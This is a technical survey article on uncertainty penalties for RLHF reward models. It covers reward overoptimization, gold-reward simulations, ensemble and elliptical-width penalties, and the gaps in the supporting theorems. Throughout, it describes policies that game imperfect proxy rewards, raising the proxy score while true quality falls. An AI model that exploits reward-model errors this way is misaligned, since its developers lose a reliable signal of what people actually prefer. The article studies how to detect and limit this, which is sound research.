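# Elliptical uncertainty penalties in language-model RLHF experiments

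## Reward models, overoptimization and the gold-reward test

Elliptical uncertainty penalties are corrections to the reward signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model toward responses people prefer. Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every response during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained to raise its scores will drift toward responses that are scored too highly. An elliptical penalty lowers the reward for responses that look unlike the reward model's training data, because its scores are less trustworthy there. Most experiments with these penalties date from 2023 to 2025, and nearly all of their methods come from earlier RLHF work.

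### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators then compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each pair of ranked responses became one comparison.

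The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator choosing $y_c$ over $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With no gap, the annotator picks either response half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model $r$ by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

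$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT developers shifted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer swapped. Developers remove the layer that converts the network's final internal vector into next-token scores and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as

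$$r(x,y) = \phi^\top e(x,y)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the last-layer embedding, the vector of $d$ numbers that the network computes for the prompt and response together, and $\phi$ is the reward head, a list of $d$ weights. Training normally adjusts both, but much of the information in the embedding comes from pretraining on huge text corpora, while the head is learned from the preference data alone.

### Optimizing against the reward

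The language model under training goes by the name of policy, $\pi$. Developers want it to earn high reward without straying far from the fine-tuned model where it began, so they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree and is measured in nats. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training.

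This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Its exponential amplifies errors in the reward model, which explains much of the trouble described below. If the reward model overrates one response by a single point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, under the optimal policy.

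Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly over all possible texts. The usual substitute is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and a further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The advantage $A_t$ of a token measures how much better things turned out than that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but in small steps. In the compact form that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it maximizes

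$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the previous one. Once that ratio leaves the band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving further gains nothing. In language-model training the KL penalty usually enters through the reward, token by token.

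Best-of-n has the same goal but doesn't change the policy's weights. It samples $n$ responses from a fixed model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Researchers commonly calculate its KL divergence from the starting model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is a good approximation when $n is not too large and responses are long enough that sampling the same text twice is very unlikely.

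### Overoptimization and its simulated test

Both methods optimize an imperfect score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarization policies against one reward model, using PPO with stronger and weaker KL penalties, and asked human labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. The stage at which the optimized reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls is called overoptimization.

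Human judgments at every point of such a curve are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons between pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and plotted both the proxy reward and the gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimization used only the proxy reward.

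Proxy reward climbed throughout. Gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two fitted constants $a$ and $c$ described the gold reward gained over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/c$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the result at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies gave higher peaks and gentler declines. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different model family, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

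Gao and colleagues separated two mechanisms that matter for any uncertainty penalty. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, so gold reward would rise more slowly than proxy reward but would not fall. If the noise varied as much as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward. They attributed most of the decline in gold reward to the second mechanism, in which the policy leaves the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, and a proxy that had learned this rule would keep rewarding length well after extra length stopped helping. A penalty that grows with distance from the training data targets this second mechanism.

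The KL penalty can also defend against overoptimization by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, but KL divergence contains no information about whether the reward model is right where the policy ends up. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like early stopping. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached, whatever the penalty, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty could remove overoptimization by itself, but only at a strength that significantly reduced performance.

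More preference data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. It varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. That peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a $\log M$ curve fits almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The paper's theory also ties the useful KL budget to the logarithm of $M$, because beyond that budget the preference data provide no more information to guide optimization.

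### What a gold score can establish

The gold-reward test makes it practical to measure a whole overoptimization curve. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million with proxy and gold models, which took about 700 GPU-hours. No team of annotators could label that many responses. The test also lets researchers compare two defences using the same proxy and gold models, which is its main use in work on uncertainty penalties.

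The gold reward model is itself a learned model. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also worried that reward models resemble one another, and their proxy and gold models shared the GPT-3 architecture. The plot does not show errors that both models make. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, and when the better version was also shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges. If the gold and proxy models share a bias toward length, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve on both curves. Aouad and colleagues took gold and proxy models from different model families, which should reduce shared errors but can hardly remove them. A heavily optimized policy may also produce text unlike the gold model's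 training data, so gold scores are probably least reliable at the far right of the plot, where the interesting differences between defences tend to appear.

Label noise is another difference between simulation and practice. Gao and colleagues' gold model gives consistent labels, whereas the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold labels in some of their experiments to imitate this disagreement. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, and still found the slow growth with data. They left human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

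A good gold-reward result is therefore evidence that a defence works against the errors a small model makes when it imitates a larger one. The human judgments in Stiennon and colleagues' study are the reason to think these errors resemble the ones reward models make about human preferences.

### Pessimism and the ensemble penalty

If the damage comes from responses that the reward model overrates, one remedy is to stop taking its estimate at face value. Pessimism means scoring a response by a lower bound on its reward:

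$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\, U(x,y)$$

$U$ measures how uncertain the reward is for this response, and the penalty coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much reward to subtract per unit of uncertainty. The penalty can rank a response with a high but uncertain score below one with a moderate, well-supported score. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses rewards that are linear in known features and shows that a policy based on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail, while a pessimistic version does nearly as well as the data permit. The guarantee requires a coverage assumption, roughly that the comparisons are informative about the responses a good policy would give.

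The practical difficulty is where to get $U$. A reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss outputs one number and no error bar. Coste and colleagues obtained one by training several reward models, usually five, on identical data with different random seeds, so that the copies differed in the initial reward head and in the order of the examples. Where the copies disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. For $K$ models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and average $\bar r$, the ensemble penalty gives

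$$r_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

which is the mean minus a coefficient times the variance. Take five reward models that score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. The second has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1.0, so plain averaging selects it. Its variance is 3.84, however, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ its score drops to −0.52 while the first response keeps almost all of its reward. Coste and colleagues also tried the simplest pessimistic rule, taking the lowest of the five scores, which has no coefficient to tune.

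$\gamma$ is awkward to choose because variance has squared units. Doubling every reward doubles the mean and quadruples the variance penalty, so a value that suits one reward model can be far off for another. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the averaging, lowest-score and variance rules from a single formula, in which an adversary may distort the reward distribution but incurs a distortion penalty. If the uncertainty is Gaussian and the coefficient on the distortion penalty equals the KL coefficient $\beta$, then $\gamma$ should be $1/(2\beta)$. The paper also points out that the variance rule can lower a reward too far. In the example above, $\gamma = 1$ would give the second response −2.44, lower than any of the five models scored it.

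Tuning $\gamma$ cannot fix two weaknesses of an ensemble. Reward models trained from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons can agree on a wrong score, which makes the variance small where it should be large. Each additional model also takes more memory and computation to score each response. The elliptical width is an attempt to get $U$ from a single reward model, using only the last-layer embeddings it already computes.

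## Computing the elliptical width from last-layer embeddings

Zhang and colleagues compute the width from a finished reward model and its $N$ training comparisons:

1. Freeze the reward model. Run each comparison through it, once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one, and keep the last-layer embedding each time. This gives $2N$ vectors of $d$ numbers.
2. Multiply each embedding by its own transpose, which gives a $d \times d$ matrix, and add up all $2N$ of them. Add a small positive number $\lambda$, the ridge, to every diagonal entry. The result is the data matrix $M_D$.
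3. Invert $M_D$ once and store the inverse.
4. For each new response, take the embedding that the reward model has already computed in order to score it, and evaluate the quadratic form below.

With $e_1,\dots,e_{2N}$ for the training embeddings and $e$ for the embedding of the new response,

$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{2N} e_j e_j^\top, \qquad U=\sqrt{e^\top M_D^{-1}\,e}$$

Without the ridge, $M_D$ has no inverse when the embeddings don't span all $d$ dimensions, which is always the case when there are fewer than $d$ of them. Retraining the reward model changes the embeddings, so it requires repeating the whole calculation. The calculation doesn't use the annotators' choices, so $M_D$ stays the same if every chosen response is swapped with its rejected partner, or if unanimous labels are replaced with random ones.

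### The geometry

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so that the training data cover the first axis far more heavily than the second. The inverse is $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$. A response with embedding $(2,0)$ has width $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$, and one with embedding $(0,2)$ has width $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$. The two vectors have the same length, but the second has a larger width because it lies along the axis with less data. All embeddings of width 1 lie on an ellipse that extends 10 units from the origin along the first axis and 1 unit along the second, which is why the width is called elliptical.

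The same holds in $d$ dimensions once the axes are the eigenvectors of $M_D$. The squared width is the sum, over these axes, of the embedding's squared coordinate divided by the eigenvalue. If an embedding lies in a direction with no training data, the eigenvalue is $\lambda$ and the width is the embedding's length divided by $\sqrt\lambda$. Reducing the ridge $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 therefore makes widths ten times larger for responses in empty directions, which the penalty is meant to catch, and hardly changes them in well-covered directions.

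An embedding that occurs $n$ times in the training data has a width of at most $1/\sqrt n$, so no training response can reach a width of 1. The squared widths of all $2N$ training embeddings add up to at most $d$. With 50,000 comparisons and $d = 4{,}096$, a common size for models of 7 billion parameters, the root-mean-square width of a training response is at most about 0.2. Statisticians call the squared width leverage and use it in linear regression to find data points that lie far from the rest.

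Zhang and colleagues describe the width as a Mahalanobis distance, but $M_D$ measures from the origin, whereas a Mahalanobis distance normally starts from the mean of the data. A small width also doesn't guarantee that a response is close to any training response. If half the training embeddings sit at $(10,0)$ and half at $(-10,0)$, a response at $(0,0)$ has width zero, although no training response is near it. They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian regression method, with a kernel that depends on the distance between embeddings. This would flag the response at the origin, but its variance has a ceiling, so it cannot distinguish far responses from very far ones.

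### From a confidence ellipsoid to an error bound

Two assumptions turn the width into a statement about reward error. The true reward must be linear in the embedding, $r^*(x,y) = \phi^{*\top} e(x,y)$, for some unknown head $\phi^*$. And $\phi^*$ must lie close to the fitted head $\hat\phi$, inside a confidence ellipsoid of radius $b$:

$$(\phi^*-\hat\phi)^\top M_D\,(\phi^*-\hat\phi) \le b^2$$

With $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $b = 1$, the first weight of the head can be wrong by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, under which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, does the rest. For a response with embedding $e$ and width $U$,

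$$|r^*-\hat r| = \big|\big(M_D^{-1/2}e\big)^\top \big(M_D^{1/2}(\phi^*-\hat\phi)\big)\big| \le \big\|M_D^{-1/2}e\big\|\,\big\|M_D^{1/2}(\phi^*-\hat\phi)\big\| \le b\,U$$

The bound is tight because the head $\hat\phi - b\,M_D^{-1}e/U$ lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and gives the response a reward exactly $bU$ below the estimate. The penalized reward $\hat r - bU$ is therefore the lowest reward that any head in the ellipsoid assigns to that response, and $b$ is the penalty coefficient.

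All the difficulty is in showing that the ellipsoid contains $\phi^*$. That argument comes from the theory of bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a reward only for the option it picked. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, studied the case where an option with features $x$ has expected reward $\mu(x^\top\theta^*)$, for an unknown $\theta^*$ and a known increasing function $\mu$ such as the sigmoid. Their simpler algorithm picks the option with the highest

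$$x^\top\hat\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$$

where $V$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the options picked so far. This is the elliptical width with a plus sign. Bandit agents gain from trying uncertain options because they see the outcome and learn from it. A policy in RLHF normally gets no new human labels during training, so it has nothing to learn from an uncertain response, and the sign turns negative.

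Li and colleagues prove that after $t$ observations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V \le \frac{\sigma}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2t}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}$$

Here $\|v\|_V$ stands for $\sqrt{v^\top V v}$, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\mu$ over the relevant range. The radius grows with $\sqrt d$. They also prove a sharper bound without that factor, but it requires independent observations and a very large smallest eigenvalue of $V$. With their constants for the sigmoid, $\sigma = 1/2$ and $d = 4{,}096$, meeting the eigenvalue condition would take more than $10^{14}$ observations, so reward models have to use the $\sqrt d$ bound.

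Li and colleagues take the features as given, but a neural network learns its features. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) handles this case by training the whole network while measuring uncertainty only in its last layer. Its matrix is the ridge term plus the sum of outer products of last-layer embeddings, which is the form that Zhang and colleagues use. This matrix is much smaller than one over every weight in the network, which is far too big to invert. An earlier method that used every weight had to keep only the diagonal.

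The agent in both bandit papers sees a reward for one option at a time. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, uses comparisons instead. It derives a similar confidence ellipsoid for the head of a Bradley-Terry reward model and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward inside that ellipsoid. In the paper's example with four possible responses, a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are used. The loss of the pessimistic policy, chosen by worst-case reward, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

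The radius in this result also depends on how decisive the choices are, through a factor of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, $L$ is the largest length of an embedding and $B$ is the largest length of the head. The factor is 4 at $LB = 0$ and about 150 at $LB = 5$. When annotators nearly always choose the same response, their choices show which response is better but give little information about how much better it is.

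### The premises of Theorem 3.1

Zhang and colleagues state the error bound in Theorem 3.1 for a reward model with infinitely many neurons per layer and a positive definite neural tangent kernel. This kernel is a matrix whose entries each measure how similarly small weight changes affect the network's output on a pair of inputs. As its layers widen, a randomly initialized network needs smaller weight changes to fit its data. In the limit it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so a theorem about linear models can apply to it.

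Actual reward models are far from that limit. Xu and colleagues recover the regret rate of a linear bandit (regret is the total reward lost by not always picking the best option) if the number of neurons per layer is at least the cube of the number of rounds. Their experiments ran for 15,000 rounds, so the condition would require more than three trillion neurons per layer, but they used 2,000. Their proof also starts from a special random initialization in which every embedding is zero, whereas Zhang and colleagues' reward models start from a pretrained LLaMA-7B and adjust all their weights for up to three passes over the data.

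Experiments give a more convincing reason to treat the embeddings as fixed features. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers froze a network, retrained only its last layer on clean data, and made it much more robust to spurious correlations. They also cite work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels classified well once it had a head fitted to the true labels. These results suggest that a good head often exists for imperfectly trained embeddings. But they involve ordinary test data, and a good head may not exist for the text an overoptimized policy writes, which is unlike anything in the preference data.

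The kernel premise is easier to state than to transfer. Two identical inputs are enough to make the kernel matrix singular, but removing duplicates solves that, and Xu and colleagues call the condition mild. In their proof it guarantees that at every input $x$ on a fixed, finite list, the true reward splits exactly into two parts:

$$r(x) = \theta^{*\top} e(x) + \theta_0^\top g(x)\,(w^*-w_0)$$

The first part is linear in the current embedding. In the second, $\theta_0$ is the initial head, $g(x)$ is the gradient of the embedding with respect to the hidden weights $w$ at initialization, and $w^*-w_0$ is a fixed change in those weights. In a bandit problem the list contains every option the agent will ever face, so for RLHF it would have to contain every response the policy will write.

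The second part of this formula varies with the input and moves the centre of Xu and colleagues' confidence ellipsoid away from the fitted head. Theorem 3.1 has an additive constant in its place, which Zhang and colleagues drop when they turn the bound into a penalty. Dropping a constant doesn't affect the choice between responses, because subtracting it would lower every reward equally. But this constant is only an upper bound on an error that differs between responses. If that error is large, a response with a tiny width can still have a badly wrong reward, and the penalty won't reflect it.

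With $d = 4{,}096$, 50,000 comparisons, $\delta = 0.05$, $\sigma = 1/2$ and the most favourable slope, $\kappa = 1/4$, Li and colleagues' formula gives a radius of $b \approx 160$. At the typical training width of 0.2, the reward of a familiar response would be uncertain by more than 30 points in either direction, when a gap of 2 points already means an 88% preference. A penalty of that size would outweigh the reward. Zhang and colleagues instead tune $B = b^2$ (a different $B$ from the one above), trying the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, so their $b$ lies between 1 and 3.9. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up the 95% guarantee. Only the shape of the penalty, meaning which responses lose more reward than others, still comes from the theorem.

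Label noise is a further problem. In their simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random, so the better response wins at most 70% of comparisons, however large the true reward gap. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.85. More data would shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong head.

The method may still work despite this. Xu and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.02 throughout instead of using the value in their theorem, and still had lower regret than a linear bandit on all three datasets they tried. But the case for the width has to rest on experiments with reward models.

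### Individual embeddings or differences

One premise deserves a closer look because it affects the shape of the penalty as well as its size. Write $z_i = e(x^i,y_c^i) - e(x^i,y_r^i)$ for the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$. With the embeddings fixed, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\phi) = -\sum_i \big(1-\sigma(\phi^\top z_i)\big)\,z_i$$

The comparisons depend only on $z_i$, the difference between the two responses' embeddings. If both responses in every pair share some feature, it cancels, and the comparisons contain no information about its weight in the head. The matrix in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's theorem therefore sums $z_i z_i^\top$. Li and colleagues' theorem gives the same sum, because a comparison fits their model only if the feature vector $x$ is the difference $z_i$. Zhang and colleagues build the matrix from individual embeddings,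 as Xu and colleagues do, but Xu and colleagues' agent observes a reward for each option.

Zhang and colleagues' proof does not close this gap. It bounds the error in the head through a function $G(\phi)$, which weights the two embeddings in each pair by errors in the predicted choice probabilities. The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so an error of $+0.1$ in one is an error of $-0.1$ in the other, and $G(\phi)$ reduces to a weighted sum of embedding differences. This simplification, which the paper doesn't write out, shows that the proof can control the head error only in directions where the differences $z_i$ have a nonzero component. Getting an ellipsoid shaped by $M_D$ would require the differences to cover every direction roughly in proportion to the individual embeddings, and nothing in the comparisons ensures that they do.

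A small example shows how far apart the two versions can be. Let the data consist of 100 pairs, each with embeddings $(10,1)$ and $(10,0)$, and let the ridge be 1. Every difference is $(0,1)$, up to sign. The two matrices are

$$M_D = \begin{pmatrix} 20{,}001 & 1{,}000\\ 1{,}000 & 101\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_\Delta = I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 101\end{pmatrix}$$

| Vector | Width from individual embeddings | Width from differences |
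|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the shared direction | 0.01 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$, the contrasted direction | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| $(10,1)$, a training response | 0.10 | 10 |
| $(30,0)$, a response far along the shared direction | 0.30 | 30 |

Suppose the first coordinate measures politeness and the second accuracy. All 200 training responses are equally polite, so the annotators' choices can be used to estimate the weight on accuracy but not the weight on politeness. If the politeness weight is too high by 1 and the policy learns to be three times as polite as the training responses, its reward is 20 points too high relative to theirs. Summing over individual embeddings gives this response a width of only 0.3, because the training data contain many polite responses. With $b = 3.9$, the largest value that Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty is about 1.2 points.

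Under $M_D$, an error of 1 in the politeness weight puts the true head at a distance of $\sqrt{20{,}001} \approx 141$ from the fitted one. With 10,000 such pairs, the same error gives a distance of about 1,414, so no fixed $b$ can keep the true head inside the ellipsoid as data of this kind accumulate.

The mistake goes almost entirely one way. For any pair of embeddings,

$$e_ce_c^\top + e_re_r^\top = \tfrac12(e_c-e_r)(e_c-e_r)^\top + \tfrac12(e_c+e_r)(e_c+e_r)^\top$$

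so $M_D$ contains half of the difference matrix plus a part that reflects what the two responses have in common. It follows that, for any vector, the width from individual embeddings is at most $\sqrt2$ times the width from differences, and it can be smaller by any factor. A penalty based on $M_D$ errs toward trusting the reward model. How much this matters in practice depends on how much real pairs share. Both responses answer the same prompt, and often the same model wrote both, so the overlap is probably large.

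### A reference point

Changing the matrix only partly fixes the problem. In the example, $M_\Delta$ gives even a training response a width of 10, because it counts uncertainty about politeness that every training response shares and that cannot affect any choice between them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* discusses nearly the same case, with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, where the width of $(1,1)$ grows without limit as the ridge shrinks. The paper subtracts a fixed reference vector $v$ from every embedding before computing the width. With $v = (1,0)$, the embedding $(1,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$, whose width never exceeds 1. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding cannot change which policy earns the highest reward, but it can greatly change the uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends using the most common embedding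 in the data as $v$.

For the 100 pairs with $v = (10,0)$, this fix correctly gives the training response $(10,1)$ a small width of 0.1 and the overly polite response $(30,0)$ a large width of 20. It adds almost no computation, because $M_\Delta$ is the same size as $M_D$ and needs the same embeddings. AdvPO subtracts the embeddings of reference responses from the policy's embeddings, but it still uses the $M_D$ of individual embeddings instead of $M_\Delta$.

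The linear theory covers errors in the head and treats the embeddings as given, but a reward model can also compute poor embeddings for unfamiliar kinds of text. Because $M_D$ is built from individual embeddings, it reflects which kinds of text were in the reward model's training data, whether or not annotators had to choose between them. The width computed from $M_D$ may well be useful as a novelty detector, though the error bound doesn't justify that use.

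### The Bayesian versions

Bayesian linear regression leads to the same formula as $M_D$ and makes the hidden assumption easier to see. Suppose the weights of the head have independent Gaussian priors with variance $s^2$, and each training response comes with a numerical rating equal to its true reward plus Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon^2$. The posterior covariance of the head is then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{s^2}I+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\sum_j e_je_j^\top\Big)^{-1} = \epsilon^2 M_D^{-1}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda = \frac{\epsilon^2}{s^2}$$

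where $j$ runs over all $2N$ training responses. The posterior standard deviation of a response's reward is $\epsilon U$, the elliptical width in units of the rating noise. This also gives the ridge a meaning, as the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier bandit method, Neural-Linear, used this regression on last-layer embeddings and sampled heads from the posterior where they add a bonus.

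The regression needs a numerical rating for each response, but preference data contain none, so Zhang and colleagues use the reward model's own outputs instead. This doesn't affect the width, since the posterior covariance depends only on the embeddings. But treating the data as ratings means that $M_D$ describes how certain the head would be if annotators had scored all $2N$ responses separately, which would provide far more information than $N$ choices between them.

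The Laplace approximation starts from the loss that the reward model actually minimizes. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose inverse covariance is the second derivative of the loss plus the prior's contribution. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, notes that researchers usually apply it to a subset of the weights, such as the linear head, because the full matrix of second derivatives is too large to handle. For the head of a Bradley-Terry model, differentiating the gradient above once more gives

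$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top, \qquad p_i = \sigma(\hat\phi^\top z_i)$$

with $\lambda$ now equal to $1/s^2$. The differences appear without anyone having to choose them. Each comparison also has a weight, 0.25 when the model considers the pair a toss-up and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, for the same reason that decisive choices enlarge the radius in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound. The elliptical width with $H$ in place of $M_D$ is the last-layer Laplace standard deviation.

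Whichever matrix is used, the uncertainty in a single reward differs from the uncertainty in the difference between two rewards. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response's reward, then bounds the preference between two responses using the largest and smallest differences the intervals allow, which adds the two widths. The width of the difference vector is at most that sum and can be much smaller. In the example with 100 pairs, $M_\Delta$ gives the two training responses widths of about 10 each, which sum to about 20, while the width of their difference is 0.1. A per-response penalty, which subtracts a multiple of each response's own width from its reward, likewise counts any uncertainty that the response shares with every alternative.

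## Whether the width tracks reward-model error in the experiments

The theory does not establish whether a large width goes with a large reward error, so Zhang and colleagues measured both in a gold-reward test. They trained a policy using PPO without an uncertainty penalty and let it overoptimize. For the responses it generated during training, they compared the elliptical width with the gap between gold and proxy reward, $|r^*-\hat r|$.

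### The simulated test

The test used two public preference datasets. Anthropic HH has 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with two alternative responses and a label for the one people preferred. TL;DR has Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a human preference between them. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues:

1. fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example responses, as the starting point for both the policy and the proxy reward model;
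2. split the preference data at random into two halves, one for reward models and one for PPO;
3. trained a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters on the human preferences in the first half, starting from Vicuna-13B (a chat model derived from LLaMA) for HH and from LLaMA-13B for TL;DR;
4. replaced the human labels in that half with labels drawn from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, then flipped 30% of them at random;
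5. trained the 7B proxy on the new labels;
6. ran PPO against the proxy for 1,500 steps, with a batch size of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0, and saved the policy's responses every 10 steps.

The proxy's accuracy on validation data was 0.69 for HH and 0.76 for TL;DR. If 30% of the validation labels were also wrong, a perfect model could not score above 0.70, so presumably fewer of the TL;DR validation labels were wrong.

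Zhang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0, so nothing held the policy near its starting point. They chose this setting to provoke the most severe overoptimization, which makes large errors easy to observe. Training without a KL penalty is unusual, and in their runs on real human preferences they set the coefficient to 0.05. A policy under a KL penalty drifts less, so its responses probably cover a narrower range of widths and errors, which can make a relationship between the two harder to find.

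### What the curves show

On both datasets, the proxy reward rose throughout training, while the gold reward peaked and then declined. The elliptical width generally increased as the gap between the two rewards grew. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the width against this gap instead of the training step, and it again rose on both datasets.

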